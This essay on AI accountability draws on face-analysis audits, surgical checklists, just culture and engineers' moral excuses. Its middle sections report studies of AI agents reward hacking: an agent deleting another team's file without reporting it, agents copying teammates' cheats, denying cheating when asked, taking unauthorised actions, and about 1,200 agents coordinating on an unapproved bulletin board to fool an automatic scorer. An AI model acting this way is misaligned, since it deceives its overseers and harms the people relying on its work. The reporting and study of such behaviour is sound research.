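A decision can sometimes remove a problem completely. Twitter used an algorithm to crop pictures for previews, and users complained that it cut out Black people's faces. Twitter's own researchers found that it slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter then stopped using the algorithm for most previews (*Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). The algorithm could no longer crop those pictures unfairly, so in this case the decision is also good evidence of changed behaviour.

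### Error rates before and after a public audit

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They tested the products on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but two of the three misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

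Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, that the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

| Company | First audit (2017 tests) | Second audit (2018 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
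| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, and all three had narrowed the gaps between groups. This is strong evidence that they changed their behaviour, and fairly strong evidence that the audit caused the change. Amazon and Kairos did about as badly in 2018 as the audited companies had a year earlier, which suggests that face analysis had not been improving everywhere. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested those two in 2017, and they might have improved from an even worse position.

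Outsiders tested the companies' products and published the results with the companies' names, a practice the companies did not choose. An internal test whose results only the company saw would probably not have had the same effect.

Later work found that the improvement was narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several face-analysis tasks and found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which both companies had faced a public audit. This result suggests that audits may encourage companies to fix only what the auditors measure.

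Other face-recognition tasks carry more serious risks, which better gender classifiers do not reduce. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. A month later, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a face-recognition system wrongly matched him to a picture of a shoplifter.

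Even for the audited task, a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Out of 1,000 photographs of darker-skinned women, Face++ would have misclassified about 345 before the audit and 41 after it. If customers had used the product nine times as often after the audit, it would have made more mistakes in total. The audit probably didn't increase usage that much, but nobody seems to have measured it, so the face-recognition audits provide no direct evidence of how many people were harmed.

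### How often different developers' agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, published comparable figures for 20 recent models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is known as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

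The test covers 25 such scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
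| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, but the results measure behaviour and don't show whether the companies' safety practices caused it. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, although one company with one set of published principles made them all. The models also differ in age, size, purpose and training. A developer with thorough safety reviews may also have better engineers or more money, and either could explain a low score.

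Small differences in the ranking may mean nothing. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end is close to Gemini 4 Neon's score. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some companies on the list may be its customers.

GPT-6.2, the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, ranked first on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the company shelved Astra, also includes a test for deception. OpenAI may well have used the delay to fix the problems its tests had found. But without a score for Astra on Gray Swan's test, we can't say how much the delay contributed to GPT-6.2's top ranking.

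### Experiments on the same models

Researchers have to compare the same models with and without a safeguard to learn what it does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) makes this comparison for one of the simplest safeguards, an instruction not to cheat. Each of 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks once under each of three conditions: no such instruction, a short one, and a long one that listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

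Cheating fell from 33.0% without the instruction to 8.5% with its harshest version. Because the models and tasks stayed the same, this is much better evidence of causation than a ranking of developers. Four models cheated more when told not to, although some of that could be chance, since each condition had only 23 tasks. Models also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the computers that ran the test. As in the face-recognition audits, behaviour improved most where it was known to be monitored.

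A second set of experiments was more discouraging. When many agents work together on a large project and can see one another's submissions, a natural safeguard is to check the submissions and reject any cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Changing the label to "rejected" helped little, since most agents still copied the cheat. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents then cheated themselves.

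The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. So a review step that catches every cheat can still fail to prevent later ones. Developers might do better to remove rejected work from the shared record than to label it.

Neither study tested an ethics committee, a model card or a safety framework, and neither counted injuries. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the number of AI incidents at companies with and without such a practice.

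### The critics' reply about safety scores

Critics argue that safety scores improve because more capable models do better on nearly every test, including those labeled as safety tests, so a developer can present ordinary technical progress as the result of its safety work.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. They combined the results of standard capability tests into a single score for each of several dozen models and checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. A developer could therefore have improved on that benchmark just by training a bigger model. Other measures did not improve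 with capability in this way, and more capable models did worse on some of them, for example because they knew more about how to make dangerous weapons.

Some of Gray Swan's figures fit the critics' explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models all did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models are usually more capable, so these improvements could have come from greater capability alone.

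But capability can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but also more deceptive, which is why OpenAI shelved it. Models also rank differently on different hazards. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document, but they cheated more than their rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic. If both scores depended only on capability, the two rankings should have been similar.

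Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, which would make capability and safety seem more opposed than they are. In the study by Kouremetis, models given no instruction against cheating passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

The critics' point is about what caused any improvement in safety. If a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, its users are safer whatever the reason, but this doesn't show that the developer's review board made them safer or that abolishing the board would put them at risk.

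A more serious worry is that good scores may not carry over to real use. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks and that most did not admit to cheating when asked. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described another British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. The agents ran on models from the two companies that led Gray Swan's ranking four months later. The models in the ranking were newer, so the companies may have fixed the problem by then.

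The test conditions may also have been too easy. Faisal recounts that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool an automatic scorer. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. A low score for an agent tested alone is therefore weak evidence about how a thousand agents will behave together.

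### What happened with surgical checklists

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for longer, using deaths as the measure. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items and requires the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, and count the sponges.

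In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell by almost half. Many countries adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it.

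David Urbach and colleagues then studied 101 Ontario hospitals, comparing the three months before each one adopted the checklist with three months afterwards. Their 2014 study covered more than 200,000 operations and found no significant improvement.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
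| Ontario, 2014 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The levels aren't directly comparable, because the two studies followed patients for different periods and counted complications differently. But the Ontario study was large enough to rule out that deaths fell by close to half.

The difference has several possible explanations. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and each had a local team that trained staff and watched how they used the checklist. In Ontario, hospitals had to report that they were using it, and nearly all reported that they almost always did. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who helped found the study of patient safety, thought the most likely explanation was that many teams had not really used it. Someone can tick "team has discussed the risks" when nobody has spoken. A real discussion also requires a nurse willing to interrupt a surgeon, which depends partly on whether the hospital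 punishes people for reporting errors.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals, or the presence of observers, could have produced part of the improvement. The Ontario result is statistically compatible with both a 20% reduction in the odds of death and a slight increase, so it doesn't prove that the checklist did nothing. If the small fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 60 lives in three months.

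In a stronger trial in Norway, published in 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The three studies suggest that a checklist can prevent harm when people use it properly, and that ordering everyone to adopt it does not ensure that they will use it properly.

AI companies could easily repeat Ontario's experience. One team in Nahar and colleagues' study filled in its templates just for clients. A survey would count that team as having adopted the practice, much as the Ontario hospitals' own reports counted surgical teams that may only have ticked the boxes.

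### Why harm from AI is hard to count

AI developers and regulators rarely have figures equivalent to a hospital's counts of operations and deaths. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 618 significant. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who had no trouble with their agents had no reason to post. The number of tasks that agents completed in the same period is also missing. If reports doubled while use tripled, the total would rise even though agents had become safer.

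Even perfect records would not settle whether a practice reduces the rarest and largest harms. In the earlier example, an extra test would cut the chance of a billion-dollar disaster from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 releases with the test and 2,300 without it. Developers will not release that many frontier models soon, and nobody would agree to wait for the disasters. Defenders are therefore right that it is unreasonable to demand proof of fewer deaths for these risks. The best available evidence is that a practice changes decisions and behaviour, along with a good account of how the behaviour it prevents would hurt people.

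Companies could count common harms, however, but mostly don't. The bank makes thousands of lending decisions a year. It can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, but it could approve a small random sample of self-employed applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. Doing this before and after the software company began testing its models on self-employed applicants would give the bank evidence of the fourth kind, at the cost of a few bad loans.

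## Whether less individual blame makes systems safer

A bank can count its bad loan decisions, but often only the engineers know how a mistake got into the model, and they may keep quiet if admitting it could cost them their jobs. Some safety researchers therefore see moving blame away from individuals as a safety measure in its own right. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most serious harm has several causes, so getting rid of one careless person leaves the other causes in place.
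2. People hide their errors if they expect punishment.
3. An organisation can't fix the cause of an error it doesn't know about, so hidden errors recur.
4. Punishment therefore makes systems more dangerous, unless it deters enough errors to make up for the lost reports.

Suppose a company's engineers make 100 errors a year, and each error they report leads to a fix that prevents one error the next year. Without punishment, they report half of their errors, so they make 50 the next year. The threat of punishment makes them careful enough to avoid 10 errors a year, but they report only 9 of the remaining 90, so they make 81 the next year. If the company ignores the reports, they make 100 errors without punishment and 90 with it, so removing punishment makes systems safer only if somebody acts on the reports.

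Whether less blame makes systems safer also depends on how well punishment deters. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international network of airlines, unions and regulators, quotes both sides. The American Law Institute argued in 1962 that the prospect of conviction gives people an extra motive to take care. Other legal scholars replied that a negligent person is unaware of the risk, so a threat can't deter her. This reply is more convincing for a nurse who misreads a label in a hurry than for an engineer, who may have weeks to worry about what she has overlooked and run another test.

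### Reason's account of accidents

The psychologist James Reason gave the argument its best-known form in *Human error* (2000), which contrasts two ways of responding to accidents in medicine. Under the "person approach", an organisation blames the nurse or surgeon who made the mistake and responds with discipline, retraining or another rule. Under the "system approach", it assumes that even good staff will make mistakes and asks why its defences failed to catch this one.

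James Reason compares defences such as alarms, procedures and human checks to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. One hole rarely causes harm because the next slice blocks the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

The holes have two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the hazard, such as Rafaela Vasquez looking away from the road in Uber's test car. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and others have built into the system, sometimes years earlier, such as Uber's one-second braking delay and its decision to put only one safety driver in each car. Reason considers latent conditions the better target, because people can find and fix them before an accident, whereas specific active failures are hard to foresee.

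On this account, engineers get more attention after an accident because they create many latent conditions. But Reason does not treat them as culprits, because a design decision can create a latent condition without having been a mistake.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has applied these ideas since 1975. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends 500 feet too low, but nobody is hurt. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens if she reports it. She sends her account to NASA, the space agency, rather than to the FAA, her regulator. NASA date-stamps the detachable strip with her name on it and returns it to her without keeping a copy. It then deletes anything else that might identify her and shares what it learns with the FAA and the industry.

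The FAA may still find out about the descent from another source, such as radar, and rule that she broke the regulations. But it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years
- she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

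NASA passes reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities with the names left in. The system therefore protects people who admit to honest mistakes that did not lead to an accident. It also changes the balance between the two parts of accountability, since pilots explain more of their conduct than they otherwise would and face milder consequences.

Software companies have a similar practice, the blameless postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists typical reasons to write one, including lost data, a long outage, or a release that an engineer had to reverse. The review must identify what contributed to the failure without accusing any person or team. A blameless review of the loan model might conclude that the company's software let people delete records without alerting anyone who used the data later. It would not call the data engineer careless. Google says, from experience, that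 blameless reviews make systems more reliable, but this is a company's opinion of its own practice, not a controlled comparison.

### Whether people report more

Until August 2001, Danish pilots who reported a problem risked prosecution, and the press could obtain their reports. A new law then made reporting compulsory and prohibited the authorities from disclosing reports or prosecuting people on the basis of what they had reported. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), reports of problems in flight operations rose by more than 75%.

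GAIN gives a larger increase for Danish air traffic controllers, whose reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year. This probably exaggerates the change, because the earlier 15 all seem to have concerned aircraft that came too close together. Reports of that kind still roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50. Immunity may not explain the whole increase, because Denmark had also made it illegal not to report, and the controllers' employer introduced electronic forms and regular feedback.

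Hospital studies point in the same direction but have similar problems. Unal and Intepeler (2020), in *Medical error reporting software program development and its impact*, found that reports of medication errors rose by 234% after a hospital's children's units replaced written reports with an anonymous online system, though the online form may also have been easier to fill in. Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, trained 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital to respond more fairly to mistakes. Afterwards, the study's 400 staff nurses said they were much more willing to speak up and report errors. The study had no comparison group, and the nurses may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted.

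Results from American hospitals are less encouraging. Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety*, surveyed 270 of them. The great majority said they had adopted "just culture", a policy of not punishing honest errors, but reported responding to mistakes no less punitively than before. As with surgical checklists, a hospital can adopt the policy without changing what people do. According to Physician's Weekly, just over half of staff felt their mistakes were held against them, and only 9% of the hospitals counted self-reporting among their top three ways of finding cases to review.

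### Whether harm falls

An increase in reports does not necessarily mean fewer accidents, and in the short run it can make a safer workplace look more dangerous. Denmark's paper gives no accident figures. Edwards found no link between adopting just culture and hospital quality ratings.

Railways provide some of the best figures on harm. The Federal Railroad Administration runs a programme called C3RS, which began as a pilot in 2007. FRA (2026) explains that employees of participating railroads can report unsafe events confidentially and without fear of discipline. Reilly (2017), in a presentation for the agency, listed results after five years:

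- Derailments fell by 16% system-wide, or about 7.7 a year.
- Derailments at the largest yard fell by 31%, or about 1.4 a year.
- Transportation injuries fell by 18%.
- Disciplinary hearings fell by 39%.

The fall in hearings is little evidence of greater safety, because a programme that promises not to discipline people will reduce hearings whether or not safety improves. The result for the largest yard is also weak evidence, since these figures imply only four or five derailments a year beforehand, and a few lucky years could explain the difference. The system-wide fall is stronger evidence, but the railroads had volunteered and may have been improving for other reasons.

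In hospitals, it is hard to separate the effect of less blame from the effect of the fixes that followed. *Increasing medication error reporting rates while reducing harm* (Abstoss, Shaw and colleagues, 2011) describes an intensive care unit where reports rose while harmful errors fell. The unit had made four changes to its culture and three to its systems, so nobody can tell which of them helped. *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting* describes a newborn unit that collected anonymous reports, made several changes and then had fewer injuries caused by treatment. Its staff gave much of the credit to a rule that allowed handwritten prescriptions only in emergencies, so the same reports without that rule would probably not have made the babies safer.

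None of these studies assigned workplaces at random. They provide fairly good evidence that people report more when they have less to fear, and weaker evidence that this reduces harm.

### Just culture and three engineers

Reason himself rejected a complete ban on blame. In a foreword to GAIN's guide, he objected that organisations with "no-blame" policies failed to confront people who knowingly and repeatedly endangered others. In aviation organisations that had tried to separate culpable acts from honest ones, only about 10% of the actions behind bad events were culpable.

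Just culture usually sorts conduct into honest error, risky habit and recklessness. Suppose three engineers at different companies each release a loan model without a proper test on self-employed applicants:

- Anna runs the test, but two versions of the model have almost identical file names and she tests the wrong one.
- Ben skips the test because everyone on his team skips it before a deadline, and nothing has gone wrong in two years.
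- Carla sees an early result suggesting that the model rejects 30% of reliable self-employed borrowers. She cancels the full test because her bonus depends on the launch date.

One way to tell them apart is to use Reason's substitution test and consider whether an equally competent and well-motivated colleague might have done the same in that situation. Anna's colleagues could easily have confused the files, so her company should rename them and not punish her. Ben's colleagues also skipped testing. He and the managers who tolerated the habit need coaching, and the company should ask why its deadlines leave no time for testing. Carla consciously took a serious risk with other people's finances, so her company should discipline her.

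All three models may wrongly reject 600 people. Under a just culture, discipline does not depend on that outcome, because people have more control over their conduct than over its results.

Ben is the hardest case. A court might call him negligent, since a reasonable engineer would have run the test. GAIN's preferred policy would not punish him, and New Zealand's aviation authority similarly reserves punishment for conduct that is at least reckless. But a policy on discipline does not bind a court. If the rejected applicants have a legal claim, Ben's employer still has to compensate them.

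The person who decides which category an engineer belongs in may also not be neutral. Carla could claim that she was following a habit like Ben's. A manager who chose the confusing file names might prefer to call Anna careless. Even a policy that sounds generous can leave managers a lot of discretion. Alaska Airlines, one of GAIN's examples, promised not to discipline most employees who reported errors, but made an exception for a "series of errors" showing a general lack of care, and defined a series as "anything over one".

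### Profit, licences and victims

A company that releases a model early to beat a competitor is making a deliberate choice rather than an error it wants to discover. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that Reason's model emphasizes chance over deliberate action. Blameless postmortems similarly assume that everyone involved meant well. That assumption fits Anna's case, but reviewers who can't ask who accepted a risk, and what they stood to gain, will miss the cause of Carla's release.

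Defenders can reply that aviation's waiver and just culture both exclude deliberate violations, and that engineers who feel safe are more likely to report a dangerous tradeoff their executives made. This is a good reply as long as the protection covers the engineers who report the decision and not the executives who made it.

Aviation's reporting system also relies on the FAA's power to suspend pilots' certificates, which lets it offer a waiver to those who report. AI engineers don't need a licence, so a regulator has much less to offer them, and most have more to fear from their employers. The railway programme may therefore be a better model, because it protects employees from discipline at work.

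Aviation also differs in keeping its accident investigators separate from airlines and regulators. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them.

Victims may want more than a reduction in future errors. A self-employed woman whose business failed for lack of a loan may want the person who deleted her records to explain why they did it. In aviation, confidentiality does not cover accidents, so people hurt in a crash can still get a public investigation. An AI scheme would need to define which harms end confidentiality, because a wrongful loan rejection is much less visible than a crash. The company could explain what happened without naming the engineer, but some victims would reasonably find that inadequate.

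### Which conditions AI development meets

| Condition | US aviation | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report serious harm | Yes | In some places |
| Widely used system for reporting near misses | Yes | No |
| Protection for people who report their own errors | Yes, with exceptions | Mainly where an employer offers it |
| Licences for individuals | Yes | No |
| Independent accident investigator | Yes | Only for some products, such as cars |

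Reporting duties mostly begin once someone has been harmed. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents but does not cover near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). California's SB 53 goes slightly further by also requiring developers to report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if it has hurt nobody. New York has adopted the same definition.

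Automated monitoring can't fully replace people who speak up. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers at their company, which helps an engineer who wants to expose Carla's decision, but it gives Anna no equivalent of the pilots' waiver if she reports her own mistake. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that the EU could borrow from its own aviation law, which combines a duty to report with just culture and requires names to be removed.

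The biggest gap is the lack of an independent investigator for AI incidents. The NTSB could examine Uber's software because it was driving a car on a public road. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents have no comparable investigators. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state officials who demanded answers were attorneys general, whose job includes suing companies. Fear of liability can discourage a company from looking for its own failures. It also gives an engineer good reason to call a lawyer before telling anyone about an honest mistake that helped the agents escape.

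## Whether a process can relieve an engineer of moral responsibility

A company with a just culture may decide not to punish an engineer for a mistake, but that doesn't settle whether she was to blame for it. Engineers who think they were not to blame tend to give one of four reasons: many others contributed, someone else would have built the system anyway, they could not have foreseen the harm, or a reviewer approved the system.

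In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) examine developers' excuses using the work of Helen Nissenbaum and the political theorist Dennis Thompson on the problem of many hands. They argue that the AI industry depends on developers but marginalises them as moral agents, which lets developers not think about their own responsibilities. They consider this morally unjustifiable.

### "Many others contributed"

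This excuse assumes that blame is divided among the people who cause a harm, so that five engineers who cause it together each bear a fifth. Compensation works roughly this way, because whatever one defendant pays, the others don't have to, but one person's blame doesn't reduce another's. Suppose the data engineer on the loan team knows that his deletion will hurt self-employed applicants and hides it. A reviewer then sees a warning in the test results and ignores it because she wants to go home. She is now also to blame, but he is no less to blame, because he would have done exactly the same thing if she had been careful. Michael Zimmerman, who is lenient about ignorance, argued in 1985 that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome.

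Ordinary people seem to think that blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another, when researchers let them rate each party separately. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party from 0 to 100, and their average ratings for the malicious user, the AI system and the reckless developer add up to 215. They did blame the innocent user less once the story included a careless developer, so people sometimes trade blame off. In other experiments, participants have to trade it off because they are asked to divide 100 points between two parties.

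In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but together the torturers inflict agony. If Parfit is right, an engineer may have acted wrongly even if her own contribution seems too small to matter.

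Parfit's torturers know what they are doing together, but the loan team does not. In his 2000 book *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for harm done by a group when they intentionally take part in its joint project. That describes Volkswagen's engineers well, because they shared the aim of deceiving regulators. The loan team shared the aim of building a loan model, and the integration engineer who connected it to the bank's software was not taking part in a plan to reject the self-employed. His innocence depends on what he knew and intended, not on the size of the team.

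Engineers sometimes count the machine among the contributors to a harm. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap in AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. If so, an engineer who points to the system's autonomy has no better excuse than any other member of a large organisation.

### "Someone else would have built it"

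People who say this assume that a person is to blame only for harm that would not have happened without her. That assumption can't be right. If five soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each with a fatal shot, he would have died even if any one of them had not fired. The assumption would therefore imply that none of the five did anything blameworthy.

It is also often doubtful that a replacement would have done the same thing. If the modeller had quit, his successor might have kept a different version of the model. Finding a successor takes time, and a delay of a few months might have let somebody discover the flaw.

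The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is more persuasive when the replacement would do more harm. Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes the research, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue it with much more zeal. A utilitarian would probably tell him to accept. Williams thought this ignored George's integrity, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

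Even if George should take the job, he has a justification rather than an excuse. Someone with an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies being to blame for it, while someone with a justification claims that the act was right and has to show that the facts support this. If George takes the job to slow the research and then works as fast as the zealot would have, he loses that justification. Likewise, an engineer who joins an AI developer because she will build its systems more safely has to actually do so.

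In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) discusses company leaders who build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) on the grounds that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He isn't sure whether that is moral, but he thinks anyone who acts on this reasoning has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

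### "I could not have known"

An engineer can avoid knowing things by treating them as outside her job. In a 1999 essay, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined a man called J who schedules trains. Early in his career, J learns that what the trains carry is none of his business. Later the trains carry munitions and take Jews to extermination camps. J says afterwards that he did not know, and that it was not for someone in his position to know. MacIntyre held him responsible because J had helped to keep his job separate from the rest of his moral life. In MacIntyre's view, people can exercise moral agency only if they see themselves as more than their roles and have others around them who question their choices.

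Griffin, Green and Welie apply this framework to AI developers. Drawing on existing interview studies, they find that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but lack a strong community to scrutinise their choices ethically. Many also work in places that make it hard to act on their principles. Griffin told Maastricht University that when developers present models at conferences, the questions are all technical. If she is right, many developers are unlike J, because they are willing to think about the consequences but rarely have anyone to discuss them with. Their employers and their profession are partly responsible for that.

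Engineers cannot investigate everything, so how much they should ask depends on how bad the harm might be, how likely it is, and how much effort asking would take. The data engineer could have sent one message to find out who else used his records, but the academic who invented the person detector had no practical way of finding every power plant that might one day connect it to a gate.

### "It was approved"

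Whether approval excuses an engineer depends on what it gave her good reason to believe. Company law has a useful parallel. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report, provided that the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believed that the subject was within the expert's competence. Similarly, an engineer can reasonably rely on a review if:

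- she told the reviewer everything relevant, including her doubts
- the reviewer had the skill, time and data to check it
- the review covered the risk that later caused harm
- she has learned nothing since then that casts doubt on the result.

Suppose the tester notices a cluster of rejections she can't explain and reports it. The reviewer, a credit statistician, spends a week on it and wrongly concludes that these applicants had defaulted on earlier loans, because a credit agency gave him faulty records. The tester has done what a careful person would do, and deserves little or no blame if she then supports the release. If the reviewer had replied "looks fine" within ten minutes, she would have had no more reason to trust the model than before, and his approval would do little to excuse her.

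When the reviewer is careful, the tester is less to blame because she has better evidence that the model is safe, not because the reviewer has taken on some of her blame. He may not be to blame either, if he had no reason to suspect the records.

A review can also settle a disagreement. If the tester thinks an error rate is too high, and a committee hears her reasons but accepts the rate anyway, she can often go along with the decision. She might be wrong, and no company could function if every employee had a veto. But the committee can accept risks only on behalf of the company. The 600 self-employed applicants never agreed to its decision, so its approval excuses her less as the harm to outsiders becomes more serious.

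Some engineers may feel that their job is to build and the reviewer's job is to object, much as lawyers leave the other side's case to the opposing lawyer. Griffin, Green and Welie draw on the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who argued in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that a role does not by itself permit someone to do what would otherwise wrong people. The comparison with lawyers is also poor at companies where the reviewer can only advise, because a trial is not fair when one side's lawyer has no power.

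Having a reviewer is also a bad reason for an engineer to take less care, because relying on the review can defeat its purpose. Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws. The tester finds 80, and the reviewer finds 80% of the remaining 20, so four reach customers. Now suppose each counts on the other and finds only 40% of the flaws they could catch. The tester misses 60 and the reviewer misses 36 of those, so more flaws reach customers than the 20 that a careful tester would have missed with no reviewer.

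### Asking, objecting, refusing and reporting

An engineer who has doubts after a review can still ask questions, object, refuse to take part, report the problem or leave. She has more to lose with each step, so she needs stronger reasons for the later ones.

Objecting can remove most of an engineer's blame even if the objection fails. On the evening of January 27, 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the cold would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly had presented his evidence to people who could have stopped the launch, so it would be unfair to blame him for their decision.

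An engineer who refuses a task stops contributing to it, although the company may give the work to somebody else. Griffin also describes developers who resort to "malicious compliance", doing a task badly or claiming it is technically impossible. This might delay a harmful project, but it leaves no record of the objection, and a colleague who doesn't know the real reason may find a way to do the task.

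The philosopher Richard De George proposed a well-known test in 1981 for when engineers may, or must, report a danger outside their company. They may go public if a product threatens serious harm, they have told their superiors, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company. They are obliged to do so only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm. This standard may be too lenient, because people who foresee a disaster often have only worrying but incomplete data, as the *Challenger* engineers did.

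Even a willing engineer may not have the power to prevent harm. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 across five continents. They asked participants about their own ethical concerns rather than about a given principle such as fairness. The concerns ranged from bugs to military uses and surveillance. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them, partly because of their companies' incentives and partly because their own positions were precarious. For example, an engineer whose visa depends on her job could lose her right to stay in the country, as well as her salary, if she refuses a task.

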